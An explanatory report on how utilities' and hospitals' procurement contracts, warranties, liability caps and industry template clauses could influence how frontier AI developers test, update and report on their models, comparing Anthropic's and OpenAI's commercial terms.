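# Procurement contracts and the behaviour of frontier AI in utilities and hospitals

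## What do utilities and hospitals buy, and how could a contract change an AI model?

Electricity, gas and water utilities and hospitals increasingly buy software that runs on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, such as those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell. Few of these buyers could train such a model, but their purchase contracts can make payment depend on a test, set compensation for failures or require the seller to report what it knows. Some researchers therefore see procurement, which means choosing suppliers and agreeing terms with them, as a way to influence how developers train, test, update and report on their models. That influence depends largely on what the buyers use the models for and which intermediaries they buy through.

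### What utilities use AI for

Nobody has a reliable count of how many ways utilities use AI. In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, ordered them to file a complete inventory of their AI uses. The commission said the extent of those uses "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. The order defines an AI system as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the inventory will probably include both language models and much older statistical tools.

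Utilities use a lot of older kinds of AI, including for jobs that don't need a general-purpose model. The New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage the vegetation around its equipment. Larson (2026) reports in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* that NextEra, a Florida power company, credits AI with about $20 million in savings from better dispatch (the choice of which power plants run when).

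South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, Santee Cooper, is buying both specialised and frontier AI. Google Cloud (2026) announced in September that the utility would forecast demand with WeatherNext 2, a specialised weather model, and would use Gemini Enterprise, a workplace product built on Google's frontier model, for financial planning and routine work in several departments. Utility Dive reported that Tami Wilson, the utility's chief financial officer, told reporters a one-degree forecast error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts and cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. Wilson also said that AI agents would carry out multi-step processes autonomously, while people would remain accountable and manage the risks. The utility declined to say which processes the agents would carry out.

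The most systematic classification of utility uses of AI is Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), which sorts applications into four tiers by the harm a failure could do. Predictive maintenance and systems that retrieve safety procedures for field crews are in the lowest tier. Demand forecasting is one tier up, as is cyber defence, where AI looks for unusual traffic on operational technology (the computers that monitor or control physical equipment). Software that locates faults on the grid ranks as high consequence, because a wrong answer sends crews to the wrong place and power takes longer to restore.

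The ratings correspond more to how much time a person has to check the output than to its distance from the equipment. Jones and colleagues put the optimisation of switching sequences in the lowest tier, even though those sequences end with somebody opening or closing a breaker, because planners can review the work extensively before anyone carries it out. The low rating therefore depends on the quality of that review.

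Help for control-room operators is at an earlier stage. PNNL (2026), the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, announced in July that it would evaluate Amazon's AI tools in its test control centre, on problems such as where to shut off power during a wildfire. The tools would sort the data and a human would decide. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, has a library of more than 250 possible uses of AI. POWER Magazine quotes EPRI's AI director on some of the bolder proposals, which include copilots for system operators and the setting of switches and relays. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, reports that some 70 utility and technology people at a private roundtable made a similar distinction between productivity tools, such as document search, and operational AI, which calls for more caution.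 They expected the near-term gains to come from helping engineers and operators work faster, and did not expect to replace them.

In these accounts, a frontier model writes, searches or recommends, and a person acts on the result. None of them describes a model directly controlling a breaker or a pump.

### What hospitals use it for

Hospitals have adopted AI most widely for clinical notes. Ambient documentation tools capture the conversation between clinician and patient and draft a note, which the clinician reviews. In a 2026 survey of 120 US health systems, 68% used AI for note-taking and 36% used it to draft replies to patients' messages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic,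 the country's largest vendor of electronic health records, had adopted an ambient tool by June 2025. The study counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter once the system had begun installing a tool, so the share using one daily was presumably lower.

Record search is newer. In September 2026 OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals, to Epic's records, so that a clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit or which laboratory results to look at first. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) lists HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and five other launch partners. Arnett reports in the trade magazine *24x7* that language models have also entered parts of decision support. Arnett also notes that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranks misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology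 hazard of 2026.

The Epic connection is read-only, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*. This protects the patient's record but does less to protect treatment decisions, since a doctor may prescribe based on a summary that omits a drug allergy. In hospitals, as in utilities, the safeguard depends on a busy professional noticing the model's mistakes.

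### Who has a contract with whom

Four kinds of organisation are usually involved. A developer trains the model. A cloud provider runs it on its servers and sells access. An integrator builds it into a product, such as a records system or grid software, and sells that to the buyer, the utility or hospital responsible for the service. UC San Diego's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot* describes how UC San Diego Health began testing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in 2023. This early hospital deployment involved all four: OpenAI had trained the model, GPT-4; Microsoft supplied it as a service; Epic built it into its patient portal, MyChart; and the hospital's doctors edited the drafts.

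A contract generally binds only those who sign it. In a chain like this one, each company signs with its neighbour, so the hospital at the end often has no contract with the developer. It then cannot sue the developer for breach of contract, and it has no contractual right to see test results or refuse an update. The companies in between pass the developer's terms on to the hospital, largely as conditions on use. Anything the hospital wants from the developer has to go through those same companies, which have their own interests.

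Even a large contract can leave the buyer without a direct agreement with the model's developer. Pennic (2026) reports in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* that Abridge, which makes note-taking software, won a place in September 2026 on a $775.7 million contract with the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The department contracts with the integrator, and any outside developer whose models Abridge uses is at least one contract further away.

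Some buyers deal directly with a developer. Hospitals that use ChatGPT for Healthcare buy it from OpenAI, and Google is both the developer and the cloud provider for Santee Cooper. EPRI's consortium of more than 100 energy companies and other organisations is trying a different approach, using models made for the power sector in partnership with Articul8 and NVIDIA.

Existing contracts can also determine which route a buyer takes. One utility that Jones and colleagues describe had planned an outage-planning tool around ChatGPT, but redesigned the project after finding that its enterprise agreements covered Microsoft's Azure AI services and not ChatGPT. Since Azure also sells access to OpenAI's models, the utility may have ended up with much the same model, but with Microsoft instead of OpenAI responsible for handling its complaints.

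### The contract terms, on an invented example

In this invented example, a utility pays an integrator $2 million a year for an assistant that drafts 50,000 switching orders. A switching order is an instruction to open and close breakers in a set sequence, for instance to cut power to a line before a crew works on it. The assistant runs on a frontier model, and $200,000 of the yearly fee goes to the model's developer. One unnoticed error could cost $40 million in wrecked equipment, injuries and a long outage.

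The utility could begin with an acceptance test, which a product must pass before the buyer has to accept or pay for it. The integrator might have to show that the assistant drafts correct orders for a set of past jobs. But the developer may replace the model after the test.

A warranty is a promise that the product will have stated qualities, with a remedy, such as a repair or a refund, if it does not. The integrator might warrant that every draft order will follow the utility's written switching rules. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified events, usually claims by outsiders. If a faulty order injured a contractor who then sued the utility, an indemnity could require the integrator to pay. If the order burnt out the utility's own transformer, the utility would normally claim under the warranty.

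Two other terms limit how much a buyer can recover if a vendor breaks these promises. A liability cap limits what a party can owe, often to twelve months' fees, which here would be $2 million against a loss of $40 million. Most software contracts also exclude consequential damages, which are indirect losses from a breach, such as revenue lost during the outage.

All of these terms bind only the integrator. To bind the developer too, the utility needs a flow-down clause, which requires a supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. The integrator would have to get the same promises from the cloud provider, which would have to get them from the developer. The cloud provider or the developer can refuse, and the developer has an obvious reason to, since it has only $200,000 a year at stake.

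### Four ways a contract could act

The general case for this kind of pressure comes from Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, who argue that procurement, insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence can reward safer AI development alongside regulation. They do not claim that markets are enough. Their starting point is that uncertainty about AI puts large customers off, and they express a purchaser's or investor's position in a formula for risk-adjusted value:

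$$RAV = E(X) - \lambda \cdot \sigma(X)$$

Here E(X) is the average return the firm expects, σ(X) measures how widely outcomes spread around that average, and λ measures how much the firm dislikes the spread. A vendor who narrows the spread makes the product worth more to the firm and can charge more for it.

A contract can narrow the spread of the buyer's returns by getting the vendor either to make the model less erratic or to pay when it errs. The formula gives the same result for both, although only the first changes the model. Tomei and colleagues mention that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. This is decent evidence that worried customers can change contract terms, but not that they have changed how any provider trains its models. The formula also counts only the firm's own returns, so it leaves out harm to a patient or a household without power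 unless somebody makes the buyer pay for it.

A purchase can influence a vendor in four ways, the simplest of which is through the buyer's choice of product. Buyers favour vendors with better models, and the others improve or lose business. Hospitals on Epic had 12 ambient note-taking products to choose from in June 2025, although three of them accounted for more than 80% of installations. But these vendors are integrators, and if two of them use the same developer's model, a hospital that switches between them sends the developer no signal. The prospect of selling directly to hospitals seems to influence developers more. OpenAI reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 of its models' responses to health questions, that their feedback improves the models' behaviour, and that it continues to invest in training specifically for healthcare. Hospitals were presumably part of the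 reason for this work, along with the many individuals who ask ChatGPT about their health, and no specific contract clause was needed.

Buyers can also specify in the contract what the product must do, and use an acceptance test or a warranty to enforce those requirements. The most intensive form is joint development. For example, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) is piloting ChartGPT, a record-search tool that its hospital system developed with OpenAI. A utility with a $2 million contract would more likely send the integrator a list of requirements.

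A contract can make failure costly through warranties and indemnities. Tomei and colleagues offer a parallel from commercial property, where insurers raised premiums on buildings exposed to natural disasters and owners responded with improvements such as new roofs. Those owners paid the premiums and could also improve the buildings. In the switching-order example, the integrator would pay for a bad order, but the developer controls the model that wrote it. The integrator can still add its own checks or look for another model. The contract between the two companies determines whether the developer bears any of the cost.

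Finally, a contract can require the supplier to provide information, such as test results, known faults, notice of updates and records of what the system did. Most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read ...", an expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. Without such records, a utility would struggle to prove a breach of warranty, so the other routes depend on this one. The information developers volunteer is useful but selective. OpenAI states that physicians rated 99.1% of ChatGPT's responses safe when it worked with patient records, in 4,363 ratings across 27 kinds of task. A hospital would want to know which tasks the other 39 or so ratings came from, but the announcement doesn't break them down by task.

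### One customer's settings, or everybody's model

A contract clause can give the buyer what it wanted without changing the underlying model. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, decided in 2026 to hold off on 50 of Epic's AI features and introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). That decision changes what staff in one health system see on their screens, but not the model. The model also stays the same when an integrator gives it instructions, limits which documents it may read, filters its output or requires a person to sign. Even when a model is customised, the changes may be useful only to one buyer. Google is helping Santee Cooper build a forecasting model that allows for the microclimate around two large artificial lakes, an adjustment that is of no use to a utility in Arizona.

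The integrator's product sits between the settings and the model. If the invented utility insists on a check that rejects any order to energise a line with a crew still on it, the integrator may well build the check once and ship it to all its customers, without the developer doing anything. That could be the most valuable safety improvement in the arrangement, partly because the check works however the model behaves.

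A developer can change the model itself by using different training data, adding a test before release, correcting a fault in the next version, or retiring old versions more slowly. Developers sell one model to many customers, and retraining it for one of them is expensive and may make it worse for the others. Changing a setting for one customer costs little, so a vendor will normally try that first when a contract contains a demanding clause. Evidence that contracts change model behaviour therefore has to include some effect on customers who never signed the contract. For example, a utility's switching orders might expose a fault in the model, and correcting it might improve the notes at a hospital in another state that uses the same model.

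## What do frontier AI developers promise their customers now?

A frontier AI developer offers most of its customers the same contract, which they can usually accept with a click. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Services Agreement* therefore show what an integrator, or a hospital that buys directly, gets from the developer without negotiating. Both companies make firm promises about data and copyright but promise very little about the accuracy of the model's answers.

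OpenAI replaced its May 2025 agreement on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms. The new agreement kept the main commercial clauses. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which draws on the August 2026 text, quotes the same right to leave after a harmful update and the same exclusion of indirect losses, and reports the same twelve-month liability cap. The new agreement probably also includes OpenAI's only promise about performance, since a version the US government approved in April 2026 repeats it word for word. The May 2025 text may still cover some customers, because later updates generally don't apply to order forms both sides had already signed.

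### The contracts side by side

| | Anthropic, standard terms | OpenAI, May 2025 | OpenAI, US government, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance warranty | None: outputs come "as is" | Services will match their documentation in all material respects | Same as May 2025 |
| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual-property claims only | Intellectual-property claims only | Intellectual-property claims only |
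| Customer's indemnity | Claims over its inputs or prohibited uses | Claims over its inputs, outputs, applications or breaches | None |
| Liability cap | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, the customer's bills | Also fraud, and injury or death through negligence |
| Changes to the service | No clause on model updates | Customer may leave if an update materially reduces functionality | No material reduction without the government's consent |
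| Withdrawal by the developer | On 30 days' notice, for any reason | Mainly after an uncured breach or insolvency | Subject to the federal disputes process |
| Audit reports | Security reports, through an online portal | Latest security audit, once a year on request | Same as May 2025 |
| Who must check outputs | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Neither developer's indemnity covers claims by injured patients, which a hospital has more reason to fear than claims by copyright owners. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to "Customer Content", a term that includes the model's outputs. Read literally, if a patient sued OpenAI over something ChatGPT wrote for a hospital, the hospital would have to defend OpenAI and pay the damages. The liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the hospital's liability would be unlimited. An arbitrator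 might read the clause more narrowly, but a hospital's lawyers would want it changed before signing.

The caps are just as unhelpful for the invented utility with the switching-order assistant. The integrator pays the developer $200,000 a year, and under either standard contract that is normally the most it could recover for a faulty model. This is half a percent of the $40 million loss. The integrator would first have to show that the developer had broken a promise, and Anthropic's terms contain few promises. Both contracts also exclude indirect losses, and OpenAI's expressly denies rights to third parties such as the utility.

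Products in beta, meaning still on trial, come with even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* remove the indemnity for them and lower the cap to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI accepts no liability for its beta services. The *Service Specific Terms* also disclaim responsibility for the cloud platforms through which Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's model, Claude, so a buyer who takes that route needs to read the cloud provider's contract too.

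Anthropic can end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so a control room that depends on Claude might have a month to replace it. Anthropic can also suspend a customer's access if serving that customer would become materially more expensive, and it isn't liable for the consequences. The customer can also end the contract at any time, whereas OpenAI's contract binds both sides for a fixed term.

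OpenAI gives customers only a narrow right to leave over an update. OpenAI makes the initial decision on whether an update has materially reduced functionality, and the customer then has five business days from receiving OpenAI's notice to choose whether to leave. If the customer ends the agreement other than "for cause", any unpaid part of its minimum spending commitment falls due immediately. The May 2025 text is unclear on whether a harmful update counts as cause, so a hospital that left because the service got worse might still have to pay the rest of its commitment.

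OpenAI's audit reports cover its security policies and controls. Anthropic offers security certifications and reports such as SOC 2 Type II, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. A hospital can learn how well the developer protects its data from these reports and certifications, but not how often the model leaves an allergy out of a summary.

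### What counts as documentation?

OpenAI's warranty is the only promise about performance in either company's standard terms. Its scope depends on the term "Documentation", which OpenAI defines, circularly and very broadly, as the documentation it provides to the customer or otherwise makes publicly available. Besides technical manuals, OpenAI publishes system cards, which report how a new model did in safety and capability tests, and the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. If those documents count, a hospital could in principle claim a breach of warranty when a model does something the Model Spec rules out.

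The plain wording of OpenAI's agreement favours the hospital, since OpenAI publishes both kinds of document. California law, which governs the agreement for customers outside Europe, also allows an ambiguity that can't be resolved otherwise to be read against the party that wrote the contract. Anthropic guards against this with a clause that treats neither side as the drafter, but OpenAI's agreement has no such clause.

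"Documentation" seems more likely to mean only technical manuals than to include system cards and the Model Spec, because OpenAI uses the word for manuals elsewhere. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) tell customers who connect their own software to its models to follow the "applicable documentation" on its developer site, and under the main agreement, the Documentation should describe usage limits. The agreement also lists the policies that form part of it, and neither the system cards nor the Model Spec is on the list. Its disclaimer adds that OpenAI doesn't guarantee accurate outputs.

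Even if an arbitrator accepted the broad reading, a system card would be an awkward basis for a claim, because it reports past test results, including bad ones. If a card disclosed that a model sometimes invents laboratory values, a model that invented them would conform to its documentation. The Model Spec is more promising because it describes intended conduct. But OpenAI can rewrite it, and the definition of documentation isn't limited to the version that existed when the customer signed. Disputes also go to private arbitration, so other buyers might never learn the outcome.

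A buyer could settle much of this in advance if OpenAI agreed to add a sentence to the order form naming a particular system card and a dated Model Spec as documentation. The order form lists what the customer is buying and overrides the rest of the agreement where the two conflict. The same sentence in a hospital's own purchase order would have no effect, because the agreement voids any terms in a customer's purchase order.

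Anthropic's customers would struggle to enforce its public statements as contractual promises. The company warrants little beyond its authority to sign, and its terms limit the agreement to a list of incorporated documents. That list doesn't include its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks and which Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes as a "voluntary safety policy". Customers might be able to complain under other laws if Anthropic's public statements were misleading.

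### The one promise about training

Both standard contracts do restrict training on customer data. Anthropic may not train models on the customer's inputs and outputs, and OpenAI won't use them to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Legal Evolution, a publication on the legal industry, gave both companies perfect scores in a comparison of terms on customer data. It found that Amazon and Google, in its Gemini terms, also agreed not to use customers' inputs or outputs to improve their AI services, but did not explicitly promise to keep the data confidential.

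Developers presumably added these clauses because business customers worried about their secrets. If so, the clauses are the best sign in the standard terms that buyers can influence how a developer trains its models, and the resulting change applies to every business customer.

These promises also have a drawback for safety. When the utility's engineers correct a faulty switching order, the correction doesn't enter the training data by default, so the developer may never learn of the fault. The utility can still report it, since both companies may use customers' feedback. Customers can also choose to let Anthropic train on their data through its Development Partner Program.

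### Rules for the buyer

The most detailed safety requirements in these contracts apply to customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which forms part of its commercial terms, also covers people who use Claude through a cloud provider or an integrator's product. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It prohibits using Claude to help destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure, including power grids, water treatment plants and medical devices. Utilities and hospitals may still use Claude in their own operations, and the policy states that it doesn't exclude any industry as such.

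Its strictest rules apply to hardware that acts on Claude's output without a person's approval and could hurt somebody, such as high-voltage circuits, industrial plant and devices that give patients drugs. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment itself, or a controller that works independently of the model, must enforce limits on voltage, pressure or dose. These precautions reduce the harm a utility will suffer from a bad output, but they require no change to the model.

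The switching-order assistant would probably be exempt from these rules, because the policy excludes commands that a qualified person reviews before anyone carries them out. A utility that used Claude to decide which households to disconnect would probably need a qualified person to review each decision, and would have to tell the household that AI was involved, because the policy classifies decisions to suspend essential services as high-risk. The same duties apply in hospitals when Claude recommends a diagnosis, a treatment or a place on a waiting list. Internal drafting and summarising are exempt unless the draft is itself the recommendation.

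Anthropic has quickly changed which uses these duties cover. Its August 2025 *Usage Policy Update* limited the high-risk rules to outputs that reached consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such exclusion. Anthropic can generally change its terms with 30 days' notice, but a hospital needs Anthropic's signature to change any of them.

OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT for Healthcare are broadly similar. Its service terms of November 2026 require clinicians always to verify the information and not to rely primarily on the output for decisions about a patient. They also forbid using the product to analyse medical images, heart traces or genomic sequences. A separate clause states that OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to connect the product to Epic's patient records, though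 the clause may have a regulatory purpose, because whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. For AI agents, the customer must also provide oversight suited to the task and take responsibility for what the agents do.

These clauses make the clinician's check a contractual duty as well as good practice. If a doctor skips a review that Anthropic's policy requires and a patient sues Anthropic, the hospital may have to indemnify the company. Hospitals therefore have a reason to supervise their staff more closely, while Anthropic has less reason to worry about errors the staff would have caught.

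### Patient data

HIPAA, the main US privacy law for health records, requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with most outside companies that handle patient data for it. OpenAI forbids customers to put protected health information into its services without its Healthcare Addendum, and prohibits it in some services even with the addendum.

Anthropic reviews a customer's intended use before it offers a business associate agreement. Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* lists coverage by feature. Customers with an agreement can use some features that it doesn't cover, such as the cloud version of Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating office tasks. They can't use others, such as the trial version of Claude Slides. A nurse could therefore move from a covered feature to an uncovered one within the same product family, and the hospital's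 administrators have to prevent that.

A data agreement of this kind adds no promise about the quality of the answers. According to a copy that a customer posted in 2024, Anthropic's agreement overrides only the commercial terms that conflict with it, so the disclaimer of accuracy and the liability cap would ordinarily still apply.

Privacy promises can also depend on which model a customer uses. Anthropic may designate some models as "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs it may keep and review for safety, even if it has promised the customer not to retain data. The reviews could help Anthropic notice dangerous behaviour, but a routine move to a newer model could create more legal work for a hospital.

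### What negotiation has changed

The US government's version of OpenAI's agreement shows what a very large buyer can get. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, approved it on 30 April 2026. Besides the changes in the table, OpenAI agreed to refund unused fees if it discontinues a service and gave up arbitration. For a federal hospital, the most valuable change is that the liability cap no longer applies to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence.

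The law required much of what OpenAI conceded to the government. The government addendum explains that some standard terms conflict with procurement rules and had to change. A private hospital can't use that argument to get the same changes. The government also gave OpenAI a warranty, in place of the indemnity, that its own applications won't give rise to claims against the company.

The government version adds an explicit promise not to train models on the customer's content without the customer's agreement, except to customise a model for that customer alone. The May 2025 agreement already barred OpenAI from using that content to develop or improve its services, so the new wording mostly spells out an existing promise. None of the changes sets a standard for how OpenAI tests its models or how they behave. The closest is the government's right to refuse a material reduction in the service.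 OpenAI could honour that right without changing anything for other customers, since agencies can already use a separate environment with its own security accreditation, where new features may arrive late.

Private buyers negotiate too, though they seldom publish the results. The National Law Review describes "supercaps", which set a higher liability limit for particular harms, such as data breaches or injury to third parties. The limit is usually a multiple of the general cap. A supercap of five times the fees in the switching-order example would raise the developer's maximum liability to $1 million, still far below $40 million. Buyers seem to have more success negotiating for information than for guarantees. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a contract-software company, lists duties to disclose, audit rights and incident notices among the clauses becoming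 standard, and accuracy warranties and liability for AI hallucinations among those still disputed.

### How typical are these terms?

Many articles on AI contracts repeat statistics from *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a March 2025 Stanford Law School post that used data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. According to the website State of AI's table of these figures, 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, compared with 81% of ordinary online software vendors.

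Seventeen percent of AI vendors commit to full compliance with regulations. The same percentage warrant that their product will match its documentation, compared with 42% of ordinary software vendors. The popular claim that only 17% "warrant compliance" combines these two separate findings. The finding about documentation matters more here because it suggests that OpenAI's modest warranty is unusual among AI companies.

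It is unclear how many AI contracts these percentages are based on. TermScout's *AI Contract Risk Scoring* mentions a database of "thousands of real-world contracts", but the database covers more than AI. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022), an earlier analysis of TermScout data, used 880 vendors' standard forms, 117 customers' forms and 289 negotiated agreements, but those counts can't be assumed to apply to the 2025 figures.

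If the sample contained 50 AI contracts chosen at random, the margin of error on the 88% figure would be about nine points, so the difference from ordinary software could be due to chance. The difference in documentation warranties would still be too large for chance to explain easily. The type of contract also matters, because a vendor's standard form is its opening offer, and the 2022 analysis treated negotiated agreements as the real test of what the market accepts.

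The figures also don't describe frontier developers well. In the survey, 92% of AI vendors claim broad rights to use customers' data and only 33% offer an indemnity for intellectual-property claims, but Anthropic and OpenAI both offer that indemnity and restrict their use of customers' data. The survey is probably more accurate for the many smaller companies that sell AI products, including the integrators from whom most utilities and hospitals buy. A hospital may therefore get weaker protection from its integrator than the integrator gets from the developer.

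## What do utilities and hospitals ask for?

Utilities and hospitals rarely publish their contracts with AI suppliers, so the best record of what they want is the template clauses that their industries circulate. A buyer's lawyers copy these clauses into a draft contract, fill in the blanks and start negotiating. The vendor may refuse any of them, so only the signed contract shows which terms the buyer got.

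Both industries published templates covering AI in 2026. The Edison Electric Institute (EEI), which represents investor-owned electric companies in the US, released version 4.0 of its *Model Procurement Contract Language Addressing Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk* (2026) in June. It is the first version to address AI. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of private healthcare organisations that advises the US government on threats to the sector, released its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) in April.

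EEI's clauses mainly protect the utility's data. The council's are much broader, also covering accuracy, updates and liability for mistakes.

### The utility template

EEI wrote most of its 18-page document to help utilities comply with a cybersecurity standard for the power grid. The AI clauses take up about two pages at the end, among supporting terms that the standard doesn't specifically require.

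Under these clauses, a vendor must list every AI tool it may use and get the utility's written consent before using any. It must update the list every year, or sooner if something material changes. AI tools that handle the utility's data must run in the United States. The vendor also needs written consent to train AI on that data or to put it into a tool whose database is shared with other customers. The vendor may use generative AI in a separate environment dedicated to the utility. A cloud provider could run the same model there that everyone else uses.

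The vendor also promises that its use of AI won't infringe anyone's intellectual property, and indemnifies the utility against claims that it does. Integrators can probably accept this easily, since Anthropic and OpenAI already give them a similar indemnity.

A few of EEI's clauses do concern the model itself. The vendor must ensure that any use of personal data to train the system was lawful, and that nobody can use the system to extract personal data. Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and repeat them. An integrator can filter names and addresses out of the answers, but only the developer knows what data it used for training, and neither company could safely promise that extraction is impossible. Another clause gives the utility a licence to use the AI system, "including all Training Data, and underlying algorithms". Read literally, this covers data and algorithms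 that an integrator doesn't own and that a frontier developer would almost certainly refuse to share, though EEI may have meant only that the utility can use the finished product.

The wording needs some work before anyone signs it. For example, the vendor must name a "Senior Executive" responsible for the secure use of AI, but the definitions limit that term to the utility's executives.

The larger problem is that the AI clauses set no accuracy threshold or acceptance criteria and don't make the vendor liable for wrong answers. If the invented utility with the switching-order assistant got its integrator to sign all of them, it would know which model drafts its orders and where that model runs. But if the developer then released a new version that made more mistakes, the integrator might only have to update the list. The vendor must stop using an AI tool and tell the utility immediately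 after a breach of access or an "unauthorized change to underlying algorithms". Developers authorise their own updates, so this clause covers tampering but not a bad release.

The utility could protect itself through testing, because vendors must accept "ongoing testing and monitoring as defined by Company". It could give the assistant the same hundred old switching jobs every month and compare the results. But EEI leaves the design of the test to the utility and sets no consequence for failing it. The AI clauses also give the utility no express right to withdraw its consent to a tool, although elsewhere the template lets it revoke a vendor's access to its systems at any time.

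These gaps are easier to understand because EEI's document is about security, and utilities attach its wording to their own contracts, which can deal with performance separately. For example, Rhode Island Energy's *Professional Services Agreement* (2025), an unsigned draft for consultants who would review the company's billing systems, contains an ordinary acceptance clause. The contractor's work is tested against a specification, the contractor fixes any defects at its own expense, and no work counts as accepted until the utility confirms acceptance in writing.

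The same draft forbids the contractor to use AI without approval from Rhode Island Energy's IT department, its chief information and digital officer and its lawyers. Both sides must then sign an amendment containing the utility's terms for using AI. The draft doesn't include those terms, so a vendor can't tell from it what standard the AI would have to meet.

### The hospital guide

The council's guide covers an AI product from the decision to buy it until its retirement. Its appendices contain 17 sample clauses for commercial contracts, others for patient data agreements, and 101 questions for buyers and vendors. Many of the clauses concern how well the product works.

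The most detailed clause is about updates. The vendor must send release notes covering any changes to the AI model at least 30 days before an update. The update goes into the hospital's test environment first, and the hospital can delay or reject it if it fails the agreed checks. If performance gets worse after installation, the vendor must help the hospital return to the previous version. For urgent security patches, the Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests 72 hours' notice. The Council also warns that some vendors' major updates reset hospitals' privacy and security settings to the defaults, so staff have to find and correct them.

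The vendor also guarantees a minimum accuracy, although the sample clause leaves the percentage and the method of measuring it blank. The vendor must monitor the model for drift, meaning a gradual loss of accuracy as the data the model handles changes, and tell the hospital within 48 hours if accuracy falls by more than an agreed amount. It must also revalidate the model after every update and at least once a year. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* similarly recommends specific performance metrics instead of broad promises of accuracy.

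The sample remedies are much stronger for downtime than for wrong answers. The vendor guarantees 99.9% availability, and the hospital gets a suggested credit of 5% for each 0.1 percentage point of shortfall. If the service went down for a little over two hours in a month, availability would be about 99.7% and the credit would be 10%. If the service ran all month but left allergies out of patients' notes, the hospital would get no credit. It could still sue for breach of the accuracy guarantee, but would have to prove what the errors had cost it.

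The liability clauses don't fit together well either. One makes the vendor indemnify the hospital against third-party claims over AI outputs, provided the hospital used the product properly. That could cover lawsuits by injured patients, which developers' standard indemnities leave out. But another caps the vendor's total liability, with no exception for patient harm from AI errors unless the vendor was at least grossly negligent. The council's own drafting note warns against inappropriately capping damages for such harm. A hospital that copied the sample wording unchanged could therefore get a broad indemnity with a low limit on what the vendor would pay.

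*Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises hospitals to divide liability by cause, with separate responsibility for defects in the model's design, wrong outputs, integration errors, bad data from the hospital and failure to deliver updates. If the integrator's contract with the developer contained a matching clause, the developer could have to pay for a defective model. Proving the cause would be hard. When an AI-drafted note omits an allergy, the model may have overlooked it, or the integrator's software may never have retrieved it from the record.

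The vendor must also supply documentation with each version of the model, including test results, a description of the training data, an assessment of bias and the results of tests against deliberate attacks. An integrator can document its own product, but it would need the developer's help with most of these items.

A flow-down clause for the business associate agreements that cover patient data names OpenAI and Anthropic. Before a developer receives patient data, the integrator must get the developer to accept the same restrictions it has accepted itself. These include safeguards against AI outputs that expose patients' information, so the clause partly concerns model behaviour, but it doesn't pass on the commercial clauses about accuracy, updates or wrong outputs. According to Medical Economics (2026), standard agreements often aren't tailored to AI, and a medical practice may have to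 negotiate a ban on training general models with its patients' data.

Some of the 101 questions are about liability, including whether the vendor offers an indemnity for harm from AI errors and who is liable if the AI makes a harmful clinical recommendation. Questionnaire answers can help a hospital choose between vendors but may not be enforceable, so a careful buyer would attach the important ones to the contract.

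### Which demands would reach the developer?

An integrator can meet many of these demands without involving the developer. The table marks the ones that it can't.

| Demand | Template | What it could affect | Would the developer have to change its model or release process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hosting | Utility | Where the model runs | No, the cloud provider can arrange it |
| List of AI tools | Both | What the integrator discloses | No |
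| Intellectual-property indemnity | Both | Who pays for infringement claims | No |
| Pause after an unauthorised change | Utility | How the integrator responds to tampering | No, but the developer may have to report the change |
| No training on the buyer's data without consent | Both | What the developer trains on | Yes, but Anthropic and OpenAI already promise this |
| Lawful use of personal data in training | Utility | How the developer collects data | Yes, if its current practice falls short |
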